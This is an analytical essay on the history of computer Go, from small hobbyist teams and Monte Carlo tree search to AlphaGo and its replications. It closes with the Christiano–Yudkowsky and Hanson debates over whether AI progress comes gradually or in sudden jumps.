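The Japanese state also took some interest. The University of Alberta's *Computer Go Tournament Results* lists a 1991 Tokyo contest under the name of ICOT, the institute that ran the government's Fifth Generation computer project. Eight programs entered, and Goliath, by the Dutch programmer Mark Boon, won all five of its games. A small tournament is weak evidence of a serious research budget for Go, and a Japanese team's program finished only fourth in the 1992 Ing tournament.

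### How small the teams were

Until 1998 nearly every Go program essentially had one author, according to computer-go.info. Wulu, which began competing in 1996, had a four-person team by 1998. Its main writer was Lei Xiuyu, a professional Go player who had become a full-time programmer. A colleague played better than she did but was bad at programming, so he worked on auxiliary parts such as the library of opening sequences.

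Team programs took first, second and fifth place in the 1998 FOST Cup, and the site called it the year of the team program. But the first two later lost their places for plagiarising HandTalk, which one man had written, so the result is not good evidence that more people meant faster progress.

The pattern still held in 2013, when Grace listed Zen, Crazy Stone and The Many Faces of Go among the programs by individuals or pairs, and Fuego and MoGo among those from university groups. No large company appears in the list.

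Many small teams can together do a lot of work. At least six of the 14 programs in Guiyang in 2000 seem to have had a full-time programmer. If that was typical of a decade, full-time programmers alone did 60 person-years of work, more than twice the 25 or so that IBM had put into Deep Blue by early 1996. The review *Computer Go 1984–2000* also describes Go programs as far behind those for most other games "despite considerable work".

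The comparison with IBM is imperfect because Deep Blue's engineers could build on decades of published chess research and worked on a single machine, while Go programmers were spread across rival projects and used ordinary computers. But a lack of computing power held Go programmers back less than it did chess programmers. The British Go Association notes that before 2006, faster processors did little for the methods that the best Go programs used. A sponsor who had bought the programmers a supercomputer in 1997 would probably have wasted the money. More programmers might have helped, but only if they had found a different method.

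### Monte Carlo tree search

This method avoids the evaluation problem by playing the game to the end. From a given position, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the board is full, records who won, and repeats this many times. The share of these random games, or playouts, that Black wins estimates how good the position is for Black. Statisticians call this kind of random sampling a Monte Carlo method.

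Both sides play equally badly when they move at random, and by the end of a playout every point clearly belongs to one of them. The simple count that failed in the walled-off corner then gives the right score. Black should end up with most of that corner in most playouts, so the average favours Black, even though the program has no rule about eyes or dead groups. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) points out that Go suits this technique because a move only adds a stone to an empty point.

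Coulom calculates in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone* that estimating a move's winning rate to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 playouts. Evaluating 200 possible moves this way would take 2 million playouts, most of them for bad moves, and the result would still assume that the opponent replies at random. Monte Carlo tree search deals with both problems by giving more playouts to promising moves and building a tree of the replies that matter.

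Suppose Black has three possible moves, and the program has run 30 playouts. It gives each move a score:

score = W/N + c × √(log t / N)

W is the number of wins after that move, N is the number of playouts that began with it, t is the total number of playouts, and c is a constant, here 1. The first term is higher for moves that have done well, and the second adds a bonus for moves the program has hardly tried.

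| Move | Wins / playouts | Winning rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9/15 | 0.600 | 0.476 | 1.076 |
| B | 2/6 | 0.333 | 0.753 | 1.086 |
| C | 3/9 | 0.333 | 0.615 | 0.948 |

The program then repeats four steps:

1. **Select.** It picks B, which has the highest score. B has won only a third of its playouts, but six are too few to rule it out. The program chooses among White's recorded replies by the same formula, this time counting White's wins, and continues until it leaves the part of the tree it has already built.
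2. **Expand.** It adds the first new position to the tree.
3. **Play out.** It plays random moves from there to the end of the game. Suppose White wins.
4. **Update.** It adds the result to every position along the path. B now has 2 wins from 7 playouts and its score falls to 0.986, while A's rises slightly to 1.078, so the next playout goes to A.

After thousands of rounds, the program plays the move it has tried most often. By then most playouts go to strong moves for both sides, and the averages come close to the minimax values that a chess program calculates. Gelly and colleagues note that this version of the method will find the best move if given enough time. It can also use any extra computing power, which older Go programs could not.

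### A new idea without new money

Rémi Coulom, a researcher at a university laboratory in Lille, introduced the combination of random playouts and a growing tree in 2006. His program, Crazy Stone, won that year's Computer Olympiad on the 9-by-9 board. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the selection formula the same year, and in 2007 MoGo, a program from a French university group, won the Olympiad on the full board.

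This is close to the test described earlier, in which a new method appears without a rise in effort. The inventors were a few academics with ordinary jobs, and no large sponsor had entered the field. Some of them had access to large machines, and in August 2008 MoGo beat a professional with a nine-stone handicap on a supercomputer with 3,200 processor cores. But four months later Crazy Stone beat a lower-ranked professional with a seven-stone handicap on an eight-core personal computer, so the supercomputer was not essential.

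Effort rose after the breakthrough. Couëtoux (2013) describes a huge amount of practical work on the method in Go, and many publications, in the seven years since its invention. The order matters because an analyst who saw only that research activity and playing strength rose together might conclude that the extra work had caused the breakthrough.

More funding could still have brought the idea about sooner. Coulom recalls in *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go* that Bernd Brügmann wrote the first Monte Carlo Go program in 1993 and that it was "not taken seriously". By 2001, Bouzy and Cazenave had reported that a very simple program of this kind beat much more complex ones on the small board. Another five years passed before anyone successfully combined the method with a growing search tree.

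Hardware limited how much earlier the method could have been useful. In experiments that Grace cites, doubling the number of playouts added around 100 Elo points, and somewhat less with each further doubling. If computation per dollar doubled every two years, a program from 1993 would have had about six and a half fewer doublings than one from 2006, making it about 650 points weaker. That might have left it no better than the handwritten programs of its day. A program from 2001 would have been only about 250 points weaker. A larger field might have had strong Monte Carlo programs around five years sooner, but probably not 13.

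McCarthy's diagnosis held up less well, since Monte Carlo programs reached strong amateur level by searching the whole board rather than dividing it into parts. But Wolf (2011), in *A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go*, observed that the programs played worse, relative to people, as the board grew from 9-by-9 to 13-by-13 and 19-by-19. A larger board has room for more simultaneous fights, so the programs' inability to separate them may well have remained a handicap.

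### One stone a year

Grace's estimate that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades combines several rough sources. In the Ing challenges, programs improved by a little under a stone a year, but unevenly. The record handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in a single year, then stayed there for three years. On the KGS Go server, where programs play rated games against people, Zen gained close to one rank a year between 2009 and 2013, and one rank equals one stone.

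Grace attributes around half of the progress to hardware. If speed doubles every two years, each doubling adds 100 Elo points, and a stone is worth about 100 points, then hardware adds 50 points, or half a stone, a year. This estimate is reasonable for the Monte Carlo years, when researchers made those measurements, but doubtful for the 1980s and 1990s if faster processors hardly helped the programs of that time.

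The smooth long-run trend may also hide a jump in 2006. HandTalk's 11-stone win over players of about 6 dan implies a level of 6 kyu (kyu ranks are below 1 dan and count down as players improve). But *Learning to Play* (2026) puts GNU Go, a well-known program that used the older methods, at around 10 kyu, and says that Monte Carlo programs reached 2 to 3 dan within a few years, a gain of 11 or 12 stones. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) describes a larger gain of 18 stones, from 14 kyu to 5 dan. If the older programs were as weak as Müller's 29-stone game suggests, the new method put Go programs several years ahead of the earlier trend.

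Games against professionals are more informative after 2008, because randomness in Monte Carlo programs made their mistakes harder to exploit. These are some of the full-board results listed on computer-go.info.

| Date | Program | Professional | Handicap | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim, 8 dan | 9 stones | Won |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 7 stones | Won |
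| November 2010 | Zen | Kaori Aoba, 4 dan | 6 stones | Won |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi, 6 dan | 5 stones | Won |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya, 9 dan | 4 stones | Won |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 stones | Won |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Chikun Cho, 9 dan | 3 stones | Lost |
| November 2015 | DolBaram | Lian Xiao, 7 dan | 4 stones | Lost |

The winning handicap fell by five stones in less than four years and then stopped falling. Single exhibition games are noisy, programs also lost at most of these handicaps, and it's unclear how hard the professionals were trying. But amateur ranks show a similar pattern. Zen reached 6 dan on KGS in 2012, playing at 15 seconds a move. In 2014 Crazy Stone lost 3–1 without a handicap to Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6-dan amateur, and in 2015 Zen lost to him by the same score. *Learning to Play* concludes that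 programs did not improve much beyond 4 to 5 dan, despite a lot of effort by researchers.

### What people expected

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that Go would be even harder to program than chess, because its principles were "more qualitative and mysterious". He thought a programmer would have to formalise those principles or design a program that could learn. According to computer-go.info in 1998, there was little prospect of a program winning the top Ing prize for at least ten years. Both forecasts were correct, though the second gave only a minimum time.

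Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, was more optimistic. In 2007 he predicted in *IEEE Spectrum* that a machine could play Go at world-champion level within ten years, using the same kind of very fast search as Deep Blue on much more powerful hardware. He was right about the date. His prediction assumed that Go, like chess, was a problem that a sufficiently serious project would solve.

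Researchers who worked on Go programs disagreed about how strong Monte Carlo search could make them. Gelly and colleagues wrote in 2012 that programs were beginning to challenge top professionals. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) described the best programs as equal to very strong amateurs but still behind professionals. Wolf argued in 2011 that each gain in strength required multiplying computing power by so much that pure Monte Carlo search would not reach professional level on large boards in the foreseeable future. He thought programs would need more knowledge of Go and proposed supplying it with a function that could judge a position without playing it out.

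## AlphaGo, 2014–2017: what a large laboratory added

In 2015 DeepMind built a neural network for AlphaGo that was the kind of function Wolf had proposed. Google had bought the laboratory in 2014, reportedly for over $500 million, according to a University of Alberta timeline. The Go project began around then to test how well deep neural networks, which have many layers of units, could learn the game.

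### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two kinds of network to guide it. A policy network gives every legal move a probability, and a value network estimates which player will win. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the three stages of training these networks.

DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate strong human players. It used about 29 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS server, and adjusted the network's weights to raise the probability of the move each player had chosen. On games outside the training set, the network's first choice matched the human move 57 per cent of the time. The best published result from another group was 44 per cent.

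A copy of this network then played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training software made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from results instead of examples. The improved copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 playouts for each move.

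DeepMind trained the value network last and at first lacked enough suitable data. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so a network trained on complete human games memorised who had won each one. Its error was about twice as high on games it had not seen as on the training games. DeepMind therefore had the improved policy network play over 30 million new games and took one position from each, which almost closed the gap. No collection of human games was that large, so the fix required enough computing power to generate the data.

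During a game, the search gives each possible move a score:

score = Q + c × P × √t / (1 + N)

Q is the average result after that move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move. As in the earlier formula, N is the number of tries of that move, t is the total number of tries, and c is a constant, here 5.

Suppose the search has made 100 tries, 60 of them on one move with an average result of 0.2 and a probability of 40 per cent. That move's score is 0.2 plus a bonus of 0.33, or 0.53. An untried move with a probability of 10 per cent has a bonus of 5, so the search tries it next. An untried move with a probability of 0.1 per cent has a bonus of 0.05, so the search skips it. In the simpler formula that earlier programs started from, every untried move has an unlimited bonus, so the program has to try all 200 or so before it can concentrate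 on the good ones.

When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo estimates who is winning by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a single fast playout. DeepMind took the move probabilities from the network that imitated people, even though the self-trained copy was the better player. Silver and colleagues suggest that the imitation network worked better here because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

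### The matches

AlphaGo first beat a professional, Fan Hui, in October 2015, but DeepMind did not announce the result until January 2016. Fan was a 2-dan professional who had won the last three European championships. He lost all five formal games but won two of five faster, informal ones. Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, lost to AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016. The prize for that match was $1 million, about as much as the Ing foundation had once offered for a win without a handicap.

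| Version | Opponent | Date | Score | Playing hardware | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui | 5–9 October 2015 | 5–0 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol | 9–15 March 2016 | 4–1 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Top professionals, online | December 2016–January 2017 | 60–0 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie | May 2017 | 3–0 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaGo Master | 2017 | 89–11 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

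GPUs are graphics chips, which also suit the arithmetic of neural networks, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

Three games are too few to prove that AlphaGo was better than Ke Jie. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, nevertheless dates superhuman play to 2017 by combining that match with another result. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. Grace reasons that if the older version could win even 11 per cent of its games against him, AlphaGo Zero should win more than half. Go programs had passed human beginners by 1987, so they took at least 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play.

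### What AlphaGo Zero removed

In October 2017 DeepMind published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, which describes a version of AlphaGo that learned without any human games. This version also no longer used playouts or handmade descriptions of the board, such as how many empty points surrounded each group, and it had one network instead of separate policy and value networks. The program still had the rules of the game, and its designers used the fact that a Go position is equivalent when rotated or reflected.

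Training began from random play. For each move of a game against itself, the program searched 1,600 positions, guided by its current network, and usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict both the search's choices and the eventual winner, which made the next round of searches stronger, and the cycle repeated.

After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It used 4 TPUs, compared with 48 for the earlier version. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached the 5,185 rating in the table. For comparison, DeepMind trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

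Human games helped early versions of AlphaGo but proved unnecessary. AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, already had most of Zero's gain over the version that played Lee Sedol. Network design mattered more than human games. Switching to residual networks, which make very deep networks easier to train, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Residual networks are a clear example of an enabling input, since researchers developed them for image recognition rather than Go.

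### Ideas, people and training

Most of AlphaGo's ingredients had existed for years. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) traces learning from self-play to 1997 and the use of a neural network to shortlist Go moves to 1999, and adds that no earlier system had approached AlphaGo's scale. The difference was that deep networks now worked better. In 2014 DeepMind and a group at Edinburgh independently trained deep networks to predict Go moves, two years after such networks had transformed image recognition.

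Silver, Huang and colleagues measured what each part contributed by removing it. These are ratings on a single machine with five seconds a move.

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo, complete | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without playouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| With neither network | 1,457 |
| Crazy Stone, 2015 version | 1,929 |

With neither network, AlphaGo was much weaker than Crazy Stone, its strongest rival, so its lead did not come from better playouts. Adding the policy network put it 487 points ahead, and the value network added another 474. Roughly half of the lead therefore came from the policy network, an idea other groups were already pursuing, and the rest came from the value network, which nobody else had made work in Go.

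Facebook was one of those groups. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) described Darkforest, a program with a policy network and tree search but no value network. They trained the network on four GPUs. It performed well after about two weeks, and after hundreds of training rounds of five to six hours each, it predicted 57 per cent of human moves, the same as AlphaGo's. If that took 200 rounds, it used about 180 GPU-days, while DeepMind used 50 GPUs for three weeks, or about 1,050 GPU-days. The two groups tested on different sets of games, but there is little sign that DeepMind's extra training compute produced a better policy network.

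Darkforest reached 5 dan on KGS and came third in a computer tournament there in January 2016. Tian and Zhu report that it would have won the tournament if a time-management fault had not made it lose a winning game against Zen. Zen had also improved. According to *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), an experimental version briefly reached 7 dan that month, reportedly with the help of neural networks. Computer Go was therefore improving again before DeepMind announced its result, although some of the credit belongs to DeepMind, because Tian and Zhu had closely studied its earlier work on predicting moves.

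The difference in staff was larger. Zen came from a team of one or two, and Darkforest had two authors and some engineering help. Brundage puts the AlphaGo team at 15 to 20 people, comparable to the teams behind Deep Blue and IBM's quiz-show program Watson. Eight people worked on AlphaGo's search alone. If 15 to 20 people worked full time for the 18 months before the Fan Hui match, which is probably an overestimate, the total was 22 to 30 person-years, about as much work as IBM had put into Deep Blue by early 1996.

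The extra engineers probably explain part of AlphaGo's lead over Darkforest. Even without its value network, AlphaGo running on eight GPUs was about two amateur ranks stronger than Crazy Stone, while Darkforest used 44 GPUs to reach roughly Crazy Stone's level. Darkforest's search used the policy network only to shortlist three to five moves and then ignored the network's probabilities, whereas AlphaGo used the probabilities every time it chose a move to explore.

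The training runs that DeepMind describes for AlphaGo Fan took 50 GPUs a total of about 29 days, or four GPU-years. The real figure was higher, because this excludes failed experiments and the computing used to generate 30 million games.

### How much the playing hardware mattered

The day before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage wrote that much of AlphaGo's apparent advance might be due to its hardware. In DeepMind's tournament, Zen ran on 8 CPUs and Crazy Stone on 32. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202, plus GPUs. Brundage's evidence was a test in which Silver and colleagues ran the same program on different amounts of hardware, always with two seconds a move.

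| GPUs | Other processors | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2,937 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3,168 |

More hardware alone moved AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. Brundage noted that the one-GPU version was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen. He concluded that nobody knew how much better AlphaGo was on equal hardware, and suggested running the older programs on a large cluster to find out.

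The same figures also support a less sceptical reading. More than half of the total gain, 557 points out of 987, came from adding a second GPU. A single GPU was probably too slow to evaluate both networks for 40 parallel searches. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was already 809 points above Crazy Stone, which had more time, at five seconds a move. A university group could have afforded that machine. Going from two GPUs to 280 added only 430 points, or about 60 for each doubling.

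The large cluster mattered more against people than against other programs. Fan Hui's rating was 2,908, so a match against the eight-GPU version would have been about even. The 176-GPU version had an expected win rate of 79 per cent against him, which gives it a better than 90 per cent chance of winning a five-game match. DeepMind's hardware budget probably brought the first win over a professional forward by some months. The same budget could not have done this for Crazy Stone, which was rated almost 1,000 points below Fan Hui. At 60 points per doubling, closing that gap would have taken 16 doublings.

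Brundage also extended the trend to about five minutes a move and got a rating of around 3,500, close to Lee Sedol's. More thinking time might therefore have been nearly enough to win in Seoul. Rather than rely on it, DeepMind trained larger networks for longer.

### How far ahead of the trend?

In September 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI risk researchers, argued over how large a jump AlphaGo had been. Christiano thinks important technologies usually improve steadily, while Yudkowsky expects more abrupt changes.

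Christiano put the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui four to five stones above the programs of 2012, and attributed about one of those stones to the hardware it played on. Programs had been improving by about one stone a year, so this version was close to the trend. He at first estimated that later versions were five or six years ahead of the trend.

Yudkowsky objected to measuring the jump in stones. Elo is the obvious scale, he argued, and somebody who looks back through the possible measures can usually find one that makes events look predictable. Going from a 5-dan amateur to a top professional in four years seemed to him an enormous leap. Christiano answered that by a "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph of earlier progress dated from before AlphaGo. But he then redid the calculation in Elo and got a much larger number:

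- AlphaGo Zero, which he called AlphaZero after its chess-playing successor, was about 3,200 points above what he took to be the best program of 2012.
- Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so 3,200 points was 16 years of progress.
- It had taken about five years, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead.
- At least two of those years came from better playing hardware, and self-play made the ratings at the top too high.

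These deductions left seven to nine years. In a later note, he said his best guess, all things considered, was about ten years, and he agreed that this was a lot more than five.

This estimate starts in 2012, but DeepMind's rating of 1,929 is for the 2015 version of Crazy Stone. If we count from 2015, the 16 years of progress took two years, which puts AlphaGo Zero 14 years ahead of the trend. Christiano's figure of 11 years is still reasonable if programs hardly improved between 2012 and 2015, as their games against professionals suggest. In that case, three of the 14 years made up for the earlier lack of progress, and the other 11 put AlphaGo Zero ahead of the trend.

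The rate of 200 points a year assumes that a stone is worth about 200 points, which DeepMind's games support for strong programs. Four handicap stones, which amounted to three free moves under DeepMind's rules, raised Crazy Stone's rating by 597 points, or about 199 points per move. If a stone were worth 100 points, as assumed earlier for Grace's trend, AlphaGo Zero's lead would have been 32 years of progress, but that value suits weaker programs.

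Self-play inflation is harder to correct for. Each version trains against its predecessors and may learn to exploit their particular mistakes, so its rating can rise by more than its results against other opponents would justify. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation to keep the ratings from being unrealistically high, but no human result fixes the scale above the level of those matches. AlphaGo Master's rating was about 1,350 points above that of a player of Lee's standard. Its 60–0 record does not confirm a lead that large, because a player with a lead of only 600 points would have a 15 per cent chance of winning 60 games in a row. If the true lead was 600, the trend break shrinks by almost four years.

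The choice between Elo and handicap stones as a scale matters. DeepMind found that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones and that AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee, but the first gap was 595 Elo points and the second was 1,119. Either a stone is worth nearly twice as many Elo points near the top, as Yudkowsky suspected, or self-play exaggerated the second gap. Given these uncertainties, any estimate from about five to 12 years ahead is defensible for AlphaGo Zero, including Christiano's estimate of ten.

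AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol was less far ahead of the trend, because it needed a rating of only about 3,500 to match him. That is 1,571 points above Crazy Stone, or about eight years of progress at 200 points a year. Programs would have reached his level in 2020 if we count from 2012, or in 2023 if we count from 2015. DeepMind reached it in March 2016, four to seven years early.

Brundage reports that in 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend of the time and expected superhuman play in four years, which was almost exactly right. That trend included rapid gains from Monte Carlo search, though, and those gains soon slowed. In 2014 Coulom thought the milestone might be ten years away, while Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that it would take five at most.

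### What it cost to do it again

DeepMind did not release AlphaGo Zero's trained network, so other groups had to repeat the training. The volunteers behind Leela Zero, an open-source copy, estimated that repeating it would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware. They shared the work among many home computers, and the program took more than a year to reach top strength.

Facebook used a data centre instead. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) describes a copy that became superhuman after nine days of training on 2,000 GPUs. The project's web page, Facebook AI's *ELF OpenGo*, gives the program's record against four of the world's top 30 professionals as 20–0. The program ran on a single GPU, and the professionals had no time limit. According to *Learning to Play*, the Chinese company Tencent also built a strong program, PhoenixGo, on the same design and released its trained network.

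The cheapest of these copies came from one programmer. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained KataGo on about 27 GPUs for 19 days, and it surpassed Facebook's program. A post of the same title on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked, says KataGo began as a personal project outside work. Training took 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for Facebook's program. Both used the same model of GPU, so the roughly 50-fold reduction came entirely from better methods. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, Facebook's training would cost $1.3 million and KataGo's about $25,000.

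Some of the savings in computation came from general improvements. KataGo searched deeply on only a quarter of its moves and played the rest quickly, so it finished more games and had more results to learn from. Other improvements were specific to Go. For example, Wu trained the network to predict who would own each point at the end, so a lost game also provided feedback on which parts of the board it had misjudged. DeepMind had used more computation partly because it deliberately avoided such knowledge to keep its method general. Wu could also improve on published methods and already knew that the approach worked.

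### Could it have worked on older chips?

Brundage thought that nobody could have built a superhuman Go program 10 or 20 years earlier, even with the same algorithms. A rough calculation supports him for 20 years, but less clearly for 10. If we again assume that computation per dollar doubles every two years, AlphaGo Fan's training, which took 29 days on 50 GPUs, would have taken about five and a half months on equipment of the same price in 2010, two and a half years in 2005 and 80 years in 1995.

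Playing would have been easier than training. At two seconds a move, the eight-GPU version was about as strong as Fan Hui. To play as well, a machine of the same price would have needed 11 seconds a move in 2010 and 64 seconds in 2005, roughly what a long match allows. A sponsor with ten times DeepMind's budget could in theory have cut the training time in 2005 to about three months. But DeepMind compared many networks before choosing one, and each failed experiment would have been very expensive. Few people in 2005 used graphics chips for anything except graphics, so the true cost would probably have been higher still.

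The hardware of 2010 was therefore probably good enough for a rich laboratory that already knew what to build. The human games needed for training existed by 2012, since Tian and Zhu trained a version of Darkforest on KGS games from before that year. Monte Carlo tree search dates from 2006, and researchers had tried small neural networks on Go since the 1990s. Knowledge of how to train much deeper networks came last, and became widespread after their success in image recognition in 2012. The earliest realistic date for a program like AlphaGo Fan is thus about 2012 or 2013, two or three years before DeepMind built it, unless somebody working on Go had discovered how to train deep networks first.

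## The argument over AlphaGo and AlphaFold: neglected problems or missing ideas

By about 2013 the main ideas behind AlphaGo were available, but no large team applied them to Go until DeepMind did. In September 2021, Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump in performance to the lack of earlier investment, while Yudkowsky thought DeepMind had found a combination of ideas that worked. They were debating whether AI in general would become powerful gradually or suddenly. If jumps happen only in neglected fields, a technology that attracts hundreds of billions of dollars should improve fairly steadily. Heavy investment gives less reason to expect steady progress if jumps happen wherever somebody finds the right combination of ideas.

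### Christiano: jumps happen where few people work

Christiano's argument has four steps:

1. Before DeepMind, there was "extremely little investment in playing better go".
2. A field jumps when a large laboratory replaces individual programmers as its leader.
3. When a capability is obviously valuable, many people work on it and try many approaches. They find the easy improvements early and leave little for a newcomer.
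4. Powerful AI will be obviously valuable, so people will invest heavily in it and it will improve fairly smoothly.

He accepted that new methods replace old ones. But he thought that a new method usually starts out worse than the established one, and that if people care about the task, they invest in the new method well before it takes the lead. Anyone who plots the progress of both can then see the crossover coming. His examples of steady progress were translation, self-driving cars and image recognition, where he saw only "a long slog".

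Christiano was not certain of his conclusion. In a later discussion he gave about a 30 per cent chance that world output would double within one year without first having doubled over four years.

### Yudkowsky: the missing ingredient

Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo broke the trend even though most of its technology was standard. He concluded that a system with 95 per cent of the right ingredients may achieve far less than 95 per cent of the result. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes, for example, were much worse than the aeroplane that worked, not just a little slower.

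His clearest example was a nuclear reactor. If each splitting atom causes an average of 0.999 others to split, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 rounds. If the average is 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. A physicist who measured only the average would see steady progress from one reactor design to the next, but the output would change suddenly.

He also doubted that investors find valuable problems early. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had vaccine factories ready, though they would have been very valuable. Many companies were spending heavily on software before AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with access to a large company's computers was building a similar system. In his view, advances often occur "in places where investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap".

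The two men therefore agreed that few people had been doing what DeepMind did. They disagreed about whether valuable problems usually get more attention than Go did.

Yudkowsky's distrust of hindsight went beyond the choice of a rating scale. He pointed out that AI researchers had not announced in 2014 that they were about to beat professional Go players, and he asked whether Christiano had predicted it. But Yudkowsky's own view also yielded few predictions, and he admitted that he could not have said in 2015 that Go would be the trend to break. Christiano offered to bet on almost any measurable quantity, and they later agreed on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

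### How much of AlphaGo's jump was due to neglect?

Go programming was a small but active field. Around 2000, full-time programmers were probably doing about six person-years of work a year, and DeepMind put 22 to 30 person-years into AlphaGo before the Fan Hui match. If every person-year had been equally useful, DeepMind would have added four or five years of progress. The win over Lee Sedol came four to seven years early, which is close to that estimate.

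This supports Christiano, although the close agreement is partly luck. Six person-years a year is a minimum that leaves out the university groups that took up Monte Carlo methods after 2006. A full count would predict a smaller jump. The calculation also doesn't explain AlphaGo Zero, which may have been as much as 12 years ahead of the trend.

Comparing team sizes leaves out the tools each team had. AlphaGo without its neural networks was weaker than Crazy Stone, so a team of the same size would probably have achieved much less in 2008. Deep networks also helped small teams, including the two-person team behind Facebook's Darkforest.

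In terms of the idea production function, deep learning raised θ, the productivity of effort in Go, and DeepMind then raised E, the effort itself. The two multiply, so if deep networks made each researcher three times as productive and DeepMind's arrival made the field's effort four times as large, progress would be 12 times as fast with λ equal to 1. The new method alone would have made it three times as fast, and the extra effort alone four times. It makes little sense to ask what percentage of such a jump was due to each, but it is reasonable to say that neither alone would have been enough.

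### Who decides whether a field is uncrowded?

A commenter on the exchange objected that Christiano's theory depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. Small startups sometimes succeed where large companies have failed, and some make enormous profits. A defender of the theory can call such a startup's field uncrowded by counting only companies working on its particular problem, though the field is very crowded if one counts the whole software industry. Similarly, few people were building heavier-than-air machines when the Wright brothers began, but many were working on flight if one includes balloons and airships. A defender can therefore call any field uncrowded after a jump has happened in it.

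Other participants suggested that the boundary matters less than it seems. One proposed looking at the average return on all startups, including those that fail. If startups returned 100 per cent and the rest of the economy 5 per cent, investors would clearly be missing good opportunities, but if startups returned 10 per cent, the famous successes would look like ordinary rewards for risk. The commenter correctly replied that a normal average return is compatible with sudden technical advances by the few winners.

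Another participant expected progress to be jumpy in narrow fields and smooth in broad ones, where many advances average out. The commenter found this persuasive but pointed out that some advances matter far more than others. The Manhattan Project, for example, had a large effect even though it may have been a modest part of all military research in the 1940s.

Christiano's own reply was the best. He defined the field by a task that people care about, regardless of the method. He would be surprised if a technology that few people were working on suddenly overtook the best existing way of doing such a task. He thought this sometimes happened but accounted for only a minority of progress. This version can be tested because an analyst can choose the task and add up the spending on it before knowing the result.

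Christiano's view has counterexamples. Shipping companies had invested for generations in crossing the Atlantic quickly when two men flew across nonstop in 1919. They took about 16 hours, travelling at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner, which was more than a century ahead of the trend in speed. Christiano's side has two answers. The plane was a converted bomber, useless to most passengers, so the service people were buying did not suddenly improve. Aeroplanes were also gaining speed and range before they could cross an ocean, so someone following those gains could have predicted that they would overtake ships.

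The commenter also raised an objection that is harder to answer. A field that offers many small improvements can support many researchers, but a field that offers only a few large ones cannot. Crowded fields would then progress smoothly even if crowding did not cause the smoothness. This is another version of the problem that difficulty itself keeps people out of a field.

### Hanson's case against large jumps

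The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky on the same subject in 2008, argues that innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that most of its value comes from many small advances. He thinks computer science and AI have followed this pattern so far. If that continues, one laboratory is unlikely to get far ahead of the others. He accepts that there have been exceptions, such as nuclear weapons.

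Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, used DeepMind's 2017 program as evidence against this. "Foom" is his word for an extremely rapid rise in an AI system's abilities. As he understood Hanson, an AI system would need a lot of accumulated human knowledge and many specialised parts from different companies, and both would slow it down. AlphaGo Zero used none of the centuries of human knowledge of Go and played better without it. A single laboratory built it, with a simple design. In two years, programs had gone from never having beaten a professional to being far stronger than any human player. Yudkowsky added that he had lost money betting against such fast progress.

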